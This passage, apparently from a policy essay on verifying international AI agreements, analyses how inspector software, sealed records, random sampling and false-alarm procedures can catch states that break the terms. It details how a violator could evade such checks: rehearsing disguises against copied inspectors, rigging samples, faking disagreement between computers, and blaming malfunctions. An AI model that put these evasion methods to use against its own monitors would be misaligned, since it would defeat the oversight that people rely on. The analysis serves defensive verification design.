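The argument for layers is therefore strongest where the party cannot make an accurate replica. It can copy software exactly, but its model of the other side's hardware is only as accurate as its knowledge of that hardware, and it cannot rehearse against an unknown informant. Physical attacks can also fail by chance. An attack that works 999 times in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses. An inspector agent in Cankaya's design would always reach the same verdict on the same record, because the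 sets of computers must all produce identical results. A party with the same program and settings could therefore predict the verdict on any record.

The inspecting side could restore some uncertainty by preparing many different inspectors and choosing one at random after the party has sealed its records. The party would then need a disguise that got past most of them. This would help only if the inspectors had different weaknesses, which is doubtful if their makers trained them in similar ways.

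Rehearsal also involves people who could report it. Baker and colleagues say the employees who would know about a violation include the engineers who work on getting around the checks. They suggest that a party regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the inspecting side, so that a visit would not single anyone out as an informant. They concede that a government might find enough loyal accomplices. It would need fewer if AI did most of the search for ways to disguise the violation.

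### Old records and newer inspectors

A party can test a disguise only against inspectors that already exist. In Cankaya's design, the inspecting side can re-examine old records with newer software, so the party has to guess what future inspectors will be able to recognise. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest saving programs until analysis methods improve. They think this could deter long-running violations even if the party knows that the first checks are unreliable.

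Sealed records reverse the order of play by letting the inspecting side move last, as with the improved spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues. The inspected party cannot go back and change how it disguised those records when a better inspector appears.

However, the records have to be kept long enough for a newer inspector to examine them. Baker and colleagues put the cost of storing usage data at around 0.01 per cent of the cost of running the model, or less, so privacy is the greater obstacle. The data might include medical records or classified intelligence. Among other measures, they suggest deleting it after a short period, perhaps days, especially if no discrepancy has turned up. But a successful disguise produces no discrepancy, so this rule would delete the records that the newer inspector should examine.

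Baker and colleagues also suggest a method better suited to later inspection, in which the inspecting side chooses hashes at random and the party stores only the matching data. If 1 per cent of records contained violations, a stored sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspecting side should choose after the work is finished. Baker and colleagues warn that a party that learned immediately which requests were in the sample could manipulate it, for example by repeating a request until a harmless version was included.

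The party might also refuse the newer inspector. If it can reject any check after seeing the code, a violator could run the new inspector on its old records in private and object only if they failed. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could bind parties to accept tests that nobody has written yet. A party that then refused a reasonable test would look guilty. But this commitment would also be risky for an innocent state, because a future test might expose its secrets or wrongly flag it as a violator.

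Late discovery deters a violation only if somebody can still punish it. Suppose a violation is worth 1 to a state, which keeps that gain even if a newer inspector exposes the violation, and the penalty would be 9. The newer inspector has an even chance of recognising the disguise. If the state thinks there is also an even chance that others will be able to punish it by then, the expected penalty is 2.25, which exceeds the gain. If the violation would make the state so powerful that it puts the chance of others being able to punish it at one in ten, the expected penalty is only 0.45, and the state still comes out ahead. Re-examination therefore deters violations that bring a modest advantage over many years better than it deters a project that could quickly change the balance of power.

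### False alarms as an excuse

Cankaya gives three possible explanations for an anomaly in the records: an attempt to cheat, a random hardware error, or a mistake by the inspection software. If a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, detection deters less. But if the inspecting side treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

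Taking more samples to compensate for a low detection rate makes this problem worse. Suppose the inspector wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, and violations again appear in 1 per cent of records.

| Detection rate | Checks | Expected true flags | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 300 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 3 | 6 |

In the first row, about ten flags in eleven are correct. In the last row, the inspecting side is just as likely to catch at least one violation, but only one flag in three is correct. An honest party would also get about six flags, and chance would often raise that to eight or nine. A violator with nine flags could therefore claim that the inspector had made a few more mistakes than usual.

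A violator could also exploit the comparison of verdicts. If the sets of computers disagree, they release no finding, and the disagreement leads to an investigation. A violator that expected to be caught could make its own computers return "compliant" and blame a technical fault. That would still attract attention, but the other side would have an unexplained disagreement instead of a clear finding. Missing data is easier to judge because, in Cankaya's scheme, a party that cannot produce data matching a hash fails outright.

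Cankaya wants the parties to measure the typical causes of false alarms before the system goes into use, and to agree on a procedure for increasing disclosure that ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. The draft does not say what the investigations would involve, which it treats as partly a political question. Baker and colleagues offer a list of steps, each more severe than the last:

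- The inspecting side asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control.
- It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by checking more samples or interviewing more staff.
- It gets access to more information than the agreement normally allows. The first people to examine the party's declarations would be its own employees, and in the end the inspecting side might read the code itself.
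- In an extreme case, it demands that the party switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
- The other parties impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that nobody can build up a large violation from many ambiguous ones.

Partial penalties would hurt honest parties if the inspector were as unreliable as in the last row of the table. A violator expects about three more flags than an honest party, so the penalty per flag must be at least a third to cancel a gain of 1. At a third per flag, an honest party with six false alarms would lose 2, twice the gain from violating. If an investigation before any penalty cleared nine in ten false alarms and confirmed all the true flags, the honest party's expected loss would fall to 0.2.

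Like an audit, the investigation needs evidence from sources the party has not already prepared for the inspector, perhaps interviews or outside intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation if a party refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement on AI could make refusal itself a violation. Such a rule would weaken the excuse of a malfunction, but a state with legitimate secrets might have to choose between revealing them and being found in violation.
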